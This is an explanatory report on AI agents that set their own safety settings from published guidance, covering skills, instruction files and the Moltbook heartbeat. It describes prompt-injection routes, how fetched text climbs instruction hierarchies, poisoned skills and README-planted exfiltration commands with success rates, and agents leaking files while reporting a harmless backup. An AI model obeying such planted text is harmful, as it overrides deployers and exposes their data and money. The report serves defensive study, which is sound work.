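# AI agents that configure their own safety settings from outside guidance

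## What it means for an agent to configure itself from outside guidance

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, such as a terminal, a browser or a payment system. OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and direct through chat messages, is a popular example. It reads and writes files, runs commands and installs extensions from a public marketplace. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, report that it collected more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months of its release. An agent's settings determine what it may do without asking first. The person who installed the agent usually chooses them, but the agent can also choose its own, using advice that a stranger has published. Some publishers now write their advice for agents to use this way.

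An agent's safety posture is the set of permissions, limits, approval requirements and monitoring under which it runs. An OpenClaw user sets two parts of this posture by confining the agent's commands to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment on the machine) and listing the people who may message it in group chats. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, such as this user or a company whose agent answers customers' emails. External guidance is text or configuration from outside the deploying organisation about how an agent should behave or be set up, such as a downloadable security checklist. Whoever writes or hosts the checklist is its publisher. Self-configuration is when an agent changes its own safety posture based on guidance it has read, for instance by locking its own configuration file against further edits after reading the checklist.

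Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. AgentRisk's *AI Agent Incident Database* (2026) includes a case that OpenAI's automated testing found in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's browsing agent. The test planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email during the task and sent a resignation letter. External guidance works through the same mechanism, because it is also outside text that changes what the agent does. The difference is that the deployer wanted the guidance, which an agent cannot establish from the wording alone.

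### AgentRisk

The plainest statement of the idea is on AgentRisk, a website that collects failures of AI agents and countermeasures for each. On 10 May 2026, its front page invited developers to point an agent at the collection before deployment and "let it self-configure its risk posture".

The sample code for this is only a few lines long. The developer's program downloads the incident records and inserts them into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The code wraps the records in an instruction to read them, assess which failures could occur in the current task, and put suitable mitigations in place before taking any action. It doesn't show the downloaded text to a person or tie the program to one version of the text. AgentRisk presents the lack of a fixed version as an advantage, because the agent "can always fetch the latest".

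Outsiders can supply the records. Contributors submit structured write-ups of failures to the project's GitHub repository, where AgentRisk's own agents check them for accuracy, structure and value. Accepted submissions earn a bounty in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, with more for better documentation. AgentRisk advertises the lack of a "human bottleneck" at this stage. If another company's agent then configures itself from these records, a stranger's text can enter its system prompt without any person having read it.

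The May copy of the front page shows two sample incidents and a placeholder for more. In one, an agent sends $250,000 instead of $4. In the other, an unsecured database lets an attacker take over any agent on Moltbook, a platform for agents. The countermeasures for Moltbook include requiring authentication on the platform's internal endpoints and rotating its keys, which are the platform operator's job. An agent that reads the countermeasures before an ordinary task can't act on most of them.

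The front page had also fallen behind the site's own data file, which AgentRisk (2026) generated on 17 March and which already held 18 incidents, 14 of them rated critical. The address in the sample code differs from the one in the site's feed for the same records. These are small faults in a young project, but a developer who copies the sample relies on such details.

There is no evidence that anyone has configured an agent from AgentRisk. Searches turned up only the site's own pages, with no deployer's account and no independent review, and no sign of activity later than the copy of May. The site's main address and its repository did not open in October 2026, so it is unclear whether the project still runs. (A monitoring product also called AgentRisk advertises that it tracks more than 980,000 agents. It is unrelated, and its figure should not count as use of the incident database.)

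### Other guides written for agents

A second proposal, Agentik Safety Framework's *SAFEGUARD.md* (2026), is a more conventional checklist file that a team downloads into its project folder and runs through before each release. It sits beside AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions that an agent loads when it starts work in a folder. Companion files cover other controls, such as ESCALATE.md, which defines which actions need a person's approval. The framework's publisher expects developers, operations staff and auditors to use the checklist, and advises a team not to deploy if an item fails. However, the template comes with its items already marked "true", including the ones for a tested error-handling routine and an armed emergency stop. A person who knows the project would correct these entries, but an agent or a hurried developer who copied the file unchanged would produce a record of checks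 nobody had made. The publisher last updated the page on 13 March 2026 and offers its web domain for sale, so a later visitor may find a different publisher's text at the same address.

Neither proposal comes with evidence of adoption. The best evidence that people give security guides to agents concerns OpenClaw. SlowMist's *openclaw-security-practice-guide* is a manual written for the agent to read. The user downloads it, drops it into the chat, asks the agent to check for risks or conflicts with the current setup, then tells it to deploy the measures. These include a list of commands that require human confirmation, tighter file permissions and a nightly audit of 13 metrics. SlowMist recommends using a strong, recent model and warns that a weak one may misread the guide and leave the user worse off than with no policy. It also disclaims liability for such misreadings.

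MeshKore's *openclaw-security-practice-guide* (2026), a directory entry, lists the guide as having 2,754 GitHub stars as of 15 May 2026. Stars measure attention, and it is unknown how many of those people deployed the guide. SciAI's *Equipping Your OpenClaw with a Suit of Armor* describes one deployment, in which the writer studied the guide, applied its patches and found the effort worthwhile. In that case, the writer seems to have done the reading more than the agent did.

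Other publishers have built variations. With Knownsec's *openclaw security*, the user pastes a whole guide into the agent's chat window. Zheng and colleagues offer a skill (a folder of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) that automates the main security settings. They leave the questions of how many users adopt it and how well it protects them to future work. The tool in *ClawKeeper* (2026) writes security rules directly into AGENTS.md. In the paper's example, an agent that had printed a password on request withheld it after the rules were added. This is a single case study, but it shows outside text changing an agent's behaviour as intended.

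### Why the idea appeals

Many deployers have nobody who could configure an agent's safety settings by hand. Zheng and colleagues describe a growing number of OpenClaw users, including students and office workers, who lack the expertise to recognise an attack or a bad setting. Keeping the defaults is a poor alternative. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents insecure by default because they mix trusted and untrusted inputs with privileged access to the machine. Zheng and colleagues also cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's built-in protections held in 17% of cases on average.

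Changing the defaults is hard too. OpenClaw's permission rules apply at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), and the rules for which level overrides another are complex. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that users may weaken their protection by mistake, and that an audit can miss the error because the written policy is valid, even though it isn't what the user meant. An agent that can read forty pages of advice and edit its own settings appeals to such users, as does its price. Larger organisations also want outside help. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, security chief at Trellix, described government efforts to provide it as "barely starting".

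Speed is another reason to use outside guidance, because a database that agents read at every start could deliver a lesson the day after someone wrote it down. SC Media's commentary *Defend AI together, or fail alone* argues that companies should pool what they learn about failures. They run agents built on similar models and connected to similar systems, so one company's accident is a warning to the rest, and no company can discover every failure alone. These warnings currently spread slowly. The security firm Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and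 12% with the exact model and version.

This second argument is a good reason to publish incidents quickly and in a common format, but a weaker reason to let agents configure themselves. In the SC Media column, companies test their own agents against what they learn, so a person in each company still reviews a lesson before it changes a setting. Removing that person would speed up the adoption of lessons somewhat, including mistaken ones. The case for removing them has to rest mainly on the first argument, that many places had no qualified person to begin with.

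Delivering a lesson faster also doesn't improve its quality. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which omits material such as the agent's reasoning and browser history. Without these, whoever writes the record has to infer the cause of the incident.

### The $250,000 payment

AgentRisk's first incident is one such record to check. According to the site's data file, on 14 February 2026 an OpenClaw agent with a cryptocurrency wallet was supposed to make a routine $4 payment, but it misparsed the amount and sent $250,000 in a single irreversible transaction. The entry links to a general incident database and a security standard, but not to any report of the event.

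No independent report matches all of this. The closest is the case of Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent with its own wallet and social media account. Its owner, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, described the case in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers had created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and given it 5% of the supply. The agent had started giving a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin to people who begged from it online. Its session then crashed because a tool name exceeded a length limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and relearned its habit of giving, but it didn't learn that it already owned a large stock of the coin. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (another cryptocurrency, the sum then worth about $320), the agent bought roughly $300 of its own coin. It checked its balance only afterwards, saw 52 million coins and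 assumed they all came from the new purchase. It sent them all, worth about $450,000 by Pash's estimate.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000 in an AI-generated summary. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the coins at about $250,000 and quoted a later post by the agent, in which it claimed it had meant to send $4. AgentRisk's two headline figures are the same, so its record is probably based on that post or on coverage of it. If so, the record has the wrong date, since ForkLog reports that Pash handed over the wallet on 20 February, six days after AgentRisk's date for the payment. The record would also misdescribe a whimsical gift as a routine payment and give a cause that the owner's account contradicts. Otherwise, AgentRisk recorded a separate accident that involved the same two sums, in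 the same month and on the same software, and left no other public trace.

The cause matters to anyone who takes settings from the record. One of AgentRisk's four countermeasures is a check that the submitted amount lies within a factor of ten of the expected amount:

|log10(submitted) − log10(expected)| < 1

$250,000 and $4 differ by about 4.8 orders of magnitude, so the check would block the payment. In Pash's version, however, the agent expected to send 52 million coins and submitted that amount, so the difference is zero and the payment passes unless the expected figure comes from the purchase order instead of the agent. Two other countermeasures, a spending limit in the wallet and human approval above a threshold ("e.g., $100"), would have stopped the transfer whichever account is right. The approval threshold would also have delayed all of the agent's ordinary gifts.

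### An agent that pays invoices

A small firm with no security staff might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices from a mailbox and pay them through the bank. The agent's most important safety setting is the amount above which a person must approve a payment. The owner doesn't know what the amount should be, so she tells the agent to read a published guide and configure itself. The guide recommends $100, and the agent writes that figure into its settings. From then on, the agent pays a $60 bill for printer paper without asking her but holds a $2,400 bill until she approves it.

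If the guide had recommended $10,000, both bills would have gone out, and the owner would have noticed nothing unusual during setup. The guide might have given that figure because its author had large companies in mind, or because somebody had altered the page. A higher figure makes the agent's safety settings looser and a lower one makes them stricter, and here the figure comes from a stranger's text.

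Between that text and the payment lie five steps:

1. Publish. Somebody writes the guide, or adds to it, and puts it where agents can reach it.
2. Fetch. The agent downloads the guide, or its harness does. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its settings. AgentRisk's sample code fetches the current text, whereas a SAFEGUARD.md file stays as it was on the day the team copied it.
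3. Load. The harness places the guide among the text that the model reads. It may go into the system prompt, as with AgentRisk, into a chat message, as with SlowMist, or into an instruction file.
4. Apply. The agent turns sentences into settings. "Require approval for large payments" has to become a number, in a currency, in a field that the payment software obeys.
5. Run. The agent pays invoices under the new setting, possibly for months, until somebody or something changes it.

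In SlowMist's routine, the agent loads the guidance, the user asks it about conflicts, and only then does the user order it to deploy. AgentRisk's sample code loads and applies the guidance without waiting for a person. If the firm's owner used it, she would start the agent and not be involved again until an invoice exceeded a threshold the agent had chosen.

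## How fetched guidance enters the agent and gains authority

The invoice agent's $100 threshold came from a web page, and the payment software now enforces it as if the owner had typed it herself. A stranger's text can gain this authority because of where the harness puts it, what the owner told the agent to do with it, or both.

A language model works from a single input, its context, which the harness rebuilds before each call. The context holds the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, file contents and tool results. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, studied how 12 harnesses assemble it, including OpenClaw and three programming agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI). The team's software searched each harness's source code for where it loads text from, then ran the harness to confirm what text reached the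 model and with what rank.

### The instruction hierarchy

The harness labels each piece of text in the context with a role, and AI companies train their models to prioritize some roles over others. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The top two carry safety policies and the agent developer's built-in instructions. The assistant role covers the model's earlier output, and the tool role covers whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic and Google use four roles in a similar order.

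The ranking matters when instructions from different roles conflict, or when a critical or risky request comes from low-ranked text. Suppose the invoice agent's developer has forbidden payments to new suppliers without approval, and a new supplier claims on its invoice that the payment is already approved. The invoice arrived through a tool, so the model should follow the developer's rule.

An agent may not follow the priority ranking of its instructions, because the ranking is a habit learned in training and no software enforces it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) lists lower-priority instructions overriding higher-priority ones as a known weakness of agents. In OpenClaw's documentation, *Prompt injection* reports that in a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also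 warns that attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Harmful guidance can work without the agent hiding anything, since the deployer asked for new settings and the agent can report them truthfully. The low success rates therefore don't show how often an agent would apply a bad setting.

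Text also differs in how long it stays. Li, Cui and colleagues describe each source of text in the context by three properties:

S = (s, ρ, σ)

Here s is the text, ρ is its role and σ is its scope. The narrowest scope is one session, the next is one project, and the widest is everything the user does with the agent. If an agent looks up a security guide on the web during a task, the guide enters with the tool role and session scope, so it has the lowest rank and is gone when the agent restarts. The same text in an instruction file has a higher rank and is loaded again each time the agent starts.

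### Five ways in

Outside text usually reaches an agent through one of five channels.

| Channel | Who can change the text | When the agent sees a change | Where the text lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made at build time | The deployer's developers | When they rebuild the agent | Often the system prompt |
| Instruction file | Anyone who can write to the folder, including the agent | At the next session, sometimes sooner | System, developer or user role, depending on the harness |
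| Skill | The author, through updates, and anyone who can write to the skill folder | At the next start, or at once if the harness watches the folder | Name and description often in the system prompt, the rest later |
| Documentation server | The server's operator | At the next query | A tool result |
| Scheduled fetch | Whoever controls the web page | At the next fetch | A tool result, and a file if the agent saves it |

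When a team copies a guide into its agent at build time, the publisher can no longer change the text the agent uses. If an attacker takes over the publisher's site a month later, the agent still has the old text. Copying doesn't help if the text was already bad, since many developers paste such files straight into the system prompt, above anything a user says. Manjusha and Emani (2026), in *Poisoned Skills*, found that a poisoned skill file, loaded this way into a simple question-answering agent, raised the share of prohibited questions answered by seven open-weight models from 0.5% to 45% on average. AgentRisk, by contrast, can still change the text an agent uses, because the sample code downloads the records afresh.

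Instruction files often belong to the deployer, but they can also come from outsiders. The harness loads one set from the user's home folder at every start and another from the project folder when the agent starts there. Harnesses also search for these files more widely than many users would expect. Claude Code and Codex look in the current folder and then in each folder above it, up to the edge of the project. Gemini CLI also searches down through every subfolder. So if someone proposes a change to a shared project that includes an instruction file deep in the folder tree, a maintainer who reviews the proposal with Gemini CLI loads that file before deciding whether to accept the change.

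Claude Code keeps loading such files during a session. When it accesses a folder that contains a CLAUDE.md file, it adds the file to the context as a user message. A security guide downloaded as a folder could include its own CLAUDE.md. The model would receive that file with the authority of a user message, and the rest of the guide as tool output, which has less authority.

Harnesses also differ in the rank they give the same kind of file. Gemini CLI normally gives its instruction files the system role. OpenClaw does the same with the files that describe the agent's identity and tools, but it puts dated memory notes one level lower. Some harnesses also give a high rank to text that nobody wrote as guidance. Claude Code, for example, put the five latest commit messages (programmers' short notes on their changes) into its system-level context. Codex and Gemini CLI have since released versions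 with countermeasures, so individual placements may have changed.

### What a skill's installer approves

Skills are the channel that publishers of agent guidance use most deliberately. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have adopted it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe how a skill loads in three stages:

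1. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt.
2. When a request comes in, the model judges from the descriptions which skills are relevant. The agent then reads the full instructions of those skills.
3. If the instructions refer to further files, the agent reads them as needed. If they call for a script, the agent runs it and sees only the script's output.

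The stages keep the context short, since an agent with a hundred skills starts by loading only their descriptions. But a description affects the model even if the skill is never used, and its author influences when the agent picks the skill. Skimming the description during a review is therefore risky, because it reaches the model more often than the main instructions do.

Sources disagree about the rank of the main instructions. Li, Wu and colleagues hold that the format gives them operator-level authority, as an extension of the system prompt. According to The Hacker News' *Fake AI agent skill passed security* (2026), an agent gives them about the same authority as a user's prompt. Li, Cui and colleagues found that Gemini CLI gives them the lowest role, tool output. The sources disagree partly because they describe different harnesses, and Li, Wu and colleagues accept that the outcome of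 a conflict depends on the model and the harness. The role given to the instructions may also matter less than it seems, because in 7 of the 12 harnesses the system role already contains the skill's name and purpose, which gives the model a high-ranking reason to treat the instructions as directions.

Installing a skill also gives its author more control over the agent than the installer probably realises. Li, Wu and colleagues distinguish the actions a skill's author declares from all the actions open to the agent. The user approves only the declared actions, but the skill can direct the agent to take any action open to it. If the invoice firm installs a skill that checks the arithmetic on invoices, the firm approves reading and adding, but the skill could also direct the agent to use its access to the bank. The skill format has an optional field where an author can list the tools a skill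 needs. Claude Code considers this field when authorising tools, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

The approval doesn't expire either. It applies to the skill's identity rather than a particular version of its text, so it also covers later edits. Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw watch their skill folders and load changes immediately. An author who sends out an update, or an agent that edits the file, can therefore change the instructions while the agent is running.

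### Documentation servers

A documentation server responds to an agent's queries about a product with passages from its manual. Agents usually reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to tools and data. These servers are useful because they give the agent the current manual instead of what the model learned in training. The server's operator can change the text at any time, and the next query returns the new version. An attacker who gets a passage into the manual also reaches the agents that query the server.

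MCP keeps instructions and data somewhat separate. The server describes each of its tools in a structured form and returns its answers as tool results, which rank lowest in the hierarchy. Li, Wu and colleagues call the separation partial because the descriptions are prose that the model reads, and the answers enter the context as text next to the model's instructions. The user approves the server once, at installation. MCP doesn't require the agent to ask again before each query, and developers can publish a server without review.

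ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, were more restricted than skills. An outside service could offer only the operations in a fixed list, its text could not add to that list, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before it appeared in the store. Few people used plugins, though, because writing one required programming and the format couldn't express a long procedure. Anyone can write a skill, and it can hold forty pages of security advice, but no fixed list limits the operations it can include.

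### Moltbook's heartbeat

Moltbook, the social network where AI agents post and people may watch, spread through a skill that included a scheduled fetch. The site's front page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January 2026, when Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described the joining process in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. A user joined by sending their agent a one-line message with a link to Moltbook's skill file and a request to follow the instructions there.

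After the user pasted in one sentence, the agent read the file and saved it, with three companion files, in its skill folder. It then registered an account and sent the user a link. The user's only other step was to post a public message to prove that the agent was theirs.

A later step in the skill file was to add a task to the agent's heartbeat, an OpenClaw feature that makes the agent work through a list of periodic tasks. Whenever four hours or more had passed since its last visit, the agent was to download heartbeat.md from Moltbook's site, follow it, and note the time. Whoever controlled that file could then give new instructions to every agent that had taken this step, without users having to agree to them. Willison remarked that users had better hope the site's owner never abused this and nobody broke in. A break-in was a realistic worry, since one of AgentRisk's two sample incidents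 is an unsecured database at Moltbook.

ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a listing in OpenClaw's skill marketplace, reproduces the whole skill file. According to the file, the schedule exists because an agent without a reminder might register and then forget to take part. The file also contains a security rule, in capital letters, that the agent must never send its Moltbook key, which works like a password, to any other site. This rule is sensible safety guidance from an outside source. It had the same authority as the step that set up the fetch, and a later heartbeat file could have reversed it.

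A second listing, ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026), which ClawHub audited on 10 May 2026, gives the interval as 30 minutes. At that interval, an agent can fetch the file up to 48 times a day instead of 6, so a correction or a mistake on Moltbook's site reaches agents sooner. The listing isn't under Moltbook's name, and it is unclear whether Moltbook or the uploader shortened the interval. Neither Willison nor ClawHub reports that anyone has misused the heartbeat file.

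### Skills that point to instructions elsewhere

Moltbook's timetable was unusual, but many skills send the agent to another site for part of their instructions. The security firm Air Security surveyed 142,836 published skills in *The Circus of Skills* (2026). Li, Wu and colleagues cite its finding that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, refer to untrusted external sources of instructions. Those skills account for 6.7 million installations.

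Li, Wu and colleagues don't say what the firm counted as untrusted, and much depends on this. A link to the official manual of a well-known product might or might not count. The number of installations also isn't a count of agents, because one user may install many skills and use few of them. The Hacker News reports that the firm was launching a managed marketplace for skills, so it had a commercial interest in making public ones look dangerous.

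*50 percent of skills include external packages and URLs*, by another security company, PromptArmor, reports that 522,456 of 1,046,413 skills refer to an external web address. This count includes every skill that exchanges data with an online service, such as one that looks up the weather, so most of the links probably have nothing to do with guidance. Air Security's figure is more relevant, and one in eight is a reasonable working estimate until somebody publishes a count with a stated criterion.

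Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly (quoted in Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An audit of these 17,822 skills would have to include the linked pages and be repeated whenever a page changed.

### Why "read this and apply it" makes an order out of data

Moltbook's heartbeat file reached each agent as a tool result, the type of input with the least authority. The file could still direct the agent because the agent's own task list included an entry to follow it, and the file's instructions got their authority from that entry.

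A user's direct request has the same effect. If the owner of the invoice firm says "summarise this guide", a sentence in it such as "require approval above $10,000" is information to summarise. If she says "apply this guide", the same sentence in the same role becomes something the agent should do.

Under the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, quoted text, attached files and tool results had no authority by default. The model was to treat any instructions in them as information, unless an explicit instruction in ordinary, unquoted text delegated authority to them. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar default. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but act on what the people it works for want.

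These defaults protect an owner who asks the agent to summarize a guide, but they do much less for one who asks the agent to apply it, because her request delegates authority to the guide. The hierarchy doesn't help her either, because it only settles conflicts between instructions. She gave no figure of her own, so no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with the guide's $10,000.

The extent of such a delegation is open to interpretation. Suppose the guide also recommends switching off the payment log to save disk space. Read literally, "apply this guide" includes that change. But the owner wanted a safer agent, so a model that followed her purpose would leave the log on or ask her. She can remove some of the doubt by wording her request more precisely. If she says "take the approval threshold from this guide, but nothing above $500" and the guide recommends $10,000, the guide contradicts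 a user instruction, and her limit takes precedence under the hierarchy.

A delegation also shouldn't confer more authority than the person giving it has. If the agent's developer has capped payments at $5,000, the owner can't lift the cap, so a guide she tells the agent to apply shouldn't lift it either. AgentRisk's sample code breaks this limit by putting the publisher's text in the system prompt, which ranks above the user. Suppose the records there led the agent to ask for approval of payments above $100, and the owner later told it to pay a $2,400 bill without asking. A model that respects the hierarchy would follow the records and ask her first. She might be glad of that when the publisher's rule is stricter than her own, but if the rule is wrong, her correction has less authority than the publisher's text.

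OpenClaw's documentation lists "Read this file/URL and do exactly what it says" among the red flags that mark a message as untrusted. Moltbook's invitation used almost the same words. Knownsec's and SlowMist's methods of pasting a security guide into the chat are similar, although SlowMist has the agent look for conflicts first. The difference is that the user makes the request, and OpenClaw can't advise users to treat their own requests as untrusted.

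OpenClaw's harness puts markers around external content, names the source, and deletes strings that imitate the boundaries between roles. These labels help a model distinguish an email from the user's own messages, but they don't determine what it should do when the user has asked it to obey the labelled text. Labels are also easy to forge in many harnesses. Li, Cui and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied separate parts of the context with plain-text tags, which an outside document can copy.

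### How text climbs the ranking

Fetched text doesn't have to stay at the rank at which it arrived. Li, Cui and colleagues define two ways in which it can rise. Take a source j that an attacker controls and another source k from which the harness loads text. If text from j turns up in k in the same or a similar form (s_j ≃ s_k), it has gained privilege when either of these holds:

ρ_j < ρ_k (k has a higher role)

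σ_j < σ_k (k has a wider scope)

Both can happen in one step. The invoice agent reads on a web page that payments above $100 need approval. At first, the sentence has the tool role and lasts only for the session. The agent then writes it into the project's AGENTS.md file. From the next morning on, the harness loads the file every day with the user role or a higher one. Nothing in the context shows that the sentence came from a web page.

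Across the 12 harnesses, the team found 282 sources of text open to this kind of promotion, and its demonstration attacks worked on every harness. The total counts places, such as particular files and folders, and doesn't measure how often a model would comply with an attempt, which also depends on the model.

Li, Cui and colleagues treat the promotion as an attack because an attacker wrote the text. Self-configuration uses the same kind of promotion on purpose, as when the tool in *ClawKeeper* puts its rules into AGENTS.md. A harness that blocked every promotion would stop both the attacks and the protective rules, and one that allows them needs another way to tell good text from bad. Once the text is in the file, the agent can't make that distinction. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that it has no basis for telling an entry the user wrote from one that a skill inserted.

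### Whether a filter can help

One common defence against prompt injection is a filter that looks for instructions in material that should contain only data. An invoice shouldn't contain commands to an AI, for example, so any command in one is suspicious, whatever it says. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) argue in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that such filters can't work on skills, because an agent typically reads every line of a skill as an instruction. The filter would have to reject all skills or none. It would have the same problem with a security guide addressed to agents.

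They also showed that a harmful line can look ordinary. They added a step to Anthropic's published skill for editing PowerPoint presentations, telling the agent to back up each file after an edit. The backup script sent the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code asked for permission to run some earlier commands, and the testers chose the option not to be asked again. After that, the upload usually ran without another permission request, and in the example they show, Claude reported that it had made a backup. In the web version of Claude, a restriction on network traffic blocked the script, so the testers had to use a link that the user would need to open instead.

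The argument works against a filter that checks only whether a text contains instructions. A filter can also judge what the instructions would have an agent do, and ClawHub already runs one of this kind. Every line of the Moltbook skill was an instruction, but ClawHub's scan separated the risky ones from the rest. It marked the skill as suspicious, with medium confidence, mainly because the skill has agents fetch remote documents and follow them, which lets the operator change the agents' behaviour later. It also flagged that the listing declared no need for a key, although the skill can't work without one. It accepted the posting and commenting, which fit the skill's stated purpose.

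Schmotz and colleagues accept that scanning skills with a language model is a practical first layer of defense. But they worry that a skill's text can manipulate the scanner too, and that a harmful request may look nearly identical to a legitimate one, as when a skill shares a file with an outsider instead of a colleague. The backup step is similarly hard to detect because many legitimate skills make backups. To catch it, a scanner needs information about what the skill is supposed to do, and Li, Wu and colleagues consider the short description at the top of a skill too vague for that.

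Safety guidance is harder to scan in one way, because good guides also contain changes to permissions and approval rules. A scanner that treated every such change as a warning sign would reject SlowMist's guide along with a malicious one. But settings are easier to check than backups because the agent already has some, so software can compare the proposed value with the current one. Raising the approval threshold from $100 to $10,000 loosens the agent's limits, however innocent the stated reason, and software can detect this without guessing the author's motives. The comparison works for amounts and lists of permitted actions, but less well for advice such as "use judgement with trusted suppliers".

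The scanner must also have access to the text. ClawHub's audit of the later Moltbook listing covered the skill file, including the instruction to follow heartbeat.md, but not heartbeat.md itself. To check the instructions in heartbeat.md, a filter would have to run inside the harness and examine the file after every fetch, up to 48 times a day.

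## Guidance written or altered by an attacker

An attacker may be able to make the invoice agent raise its payment limit or give away the firm's bank login, without breaking into the firm, by putting one sentence in something the agent reads as guidance. The attacker can publish their own guidance, add a line to somebody else's, use a service that forwards contributors' text without checking it, or get a program or a website to write an instruction file on the agent's machine.

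### Hostile authors

Anyone can publish a guide or a skill, and criminals already publish fake ones in bulk. Island's *agentbaiting how 800 fake ai skills and mcp servers delivered malware* describes a campaign of roughly 7,600 malicious repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Over 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, including ones for Gmail and WhatsApp. As of July 2026, the security firm had counted more than 14 million downloads, though not every download led to an infection, according to Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware*. Most of the repositories were unrelated to AI, and the campaign was meant to deliver ordinary malware.

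A smaller campaign put the attack in the guidance itself. According to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), the software security company JFrog reported in late October 2026 that somebody had planted malicious AGENTS.md files in 42 repositories. Workloft, which runs its own agents and built a scanner in response, adds that the campaign used about 13 MB of padding. The padding may have been meant to exceed scanners' size limits. Workloft is reporting second-hand and doesn't say whether any agent followed the instructions in the files.

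An attacker can also keep malicious code out of the repository, so that a reviewer who reads every file beforehand finds none. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration aimed at Claude Code and similar agents. The project's README file gives ordinary setup steps. The software then fails on first use, and its error message gives a command to fix the problem. The agent runs the command, which fetches malicious code from the attacker's server.

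### 500 altered README files

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent follows an instruction planted in a README. The researchers collected 500 README files from GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, split evenly across five programming languages. One researcher inserted an instruction to send out a private file, usually as a step in the setup section, and two others checked that it looked plausible. The main agent tested was Anthropic's computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to a terminal, files and the network.

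Each experiment ran three times, each time on a different random sample of 200 of the files. The team counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, so sending the wrong file didn't count. The success rate reached 85% and varied little with the programming language or the line's position in the file.

Phrasing mattered more. The researchers worded the instruction as a direct command, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team, or company policy. Direct commands worked best, while company policy and team requests had moderate success. Suggestions brought more refusals, and the agent's logs show that it tended to skip them as optional. Installation instructions consist mostly of direct commands, so another command fits in better than an appeal to company policy does.

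The team also moved the instruction out of the README and behind a chain of up to five links. This table shows the number of successful runs out of seven for three ways of sending the file.

| Method | In the README | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy to a server by command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
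| Send by email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only seven runs per cell, the difference between six and seven successes is too small to establish that a link or two helps the attacker. The fall in successful uploads from seven to three is more likely to be real, though copying by command declined much less. The clearest difference is between methods, with uploads succeeding in 31 of 42 runs across all depths and emails in 8. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to treat email as risky but not an equivalent file transfer.

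They recommend that agents follow at most one level of links. This would probably help little, because in their tests the attack already worked well when placed in the README or one link away. An attacker who knew about the limit would use a page within it.

The results come from old models. The team also tested Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulation, where they followed the planted instructions between 46% and 79% of the time. The simulation only recorded whether a model called a function that would have leaked data, so these rates aren't comparable with the 85%. In a separate test, the agent OpenDevin wrote the correct command to send the file, but its sandbox blocked the connection. None of 15 human participants recognised the planted lines as an attack.

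The README experiments measured data theft, not changes to safety settings. An agent might be more willing to raise a payment threshold than to send out private data, since raising the threshold involves no private file or unfamiliar server, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Skills with a planted instruction

In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (June 2026), Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues tested newer models on skills. They assumed that a well-meaning user had installed a compromised skill and then asked for ordinary work. They combined 48 harmful instructions from Skill-Inject, a public collection of test attacks, with tasks to make 139 test cases.

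Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code, attempted the harmful action in 36.0% of cases. In the OpenCode harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted it in 52.5% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super in 12.2%. Nemotron completed fewer of its users' tasks than DeepSeek (72% versus 88%), so its low rate may partly reflect weaker ability.

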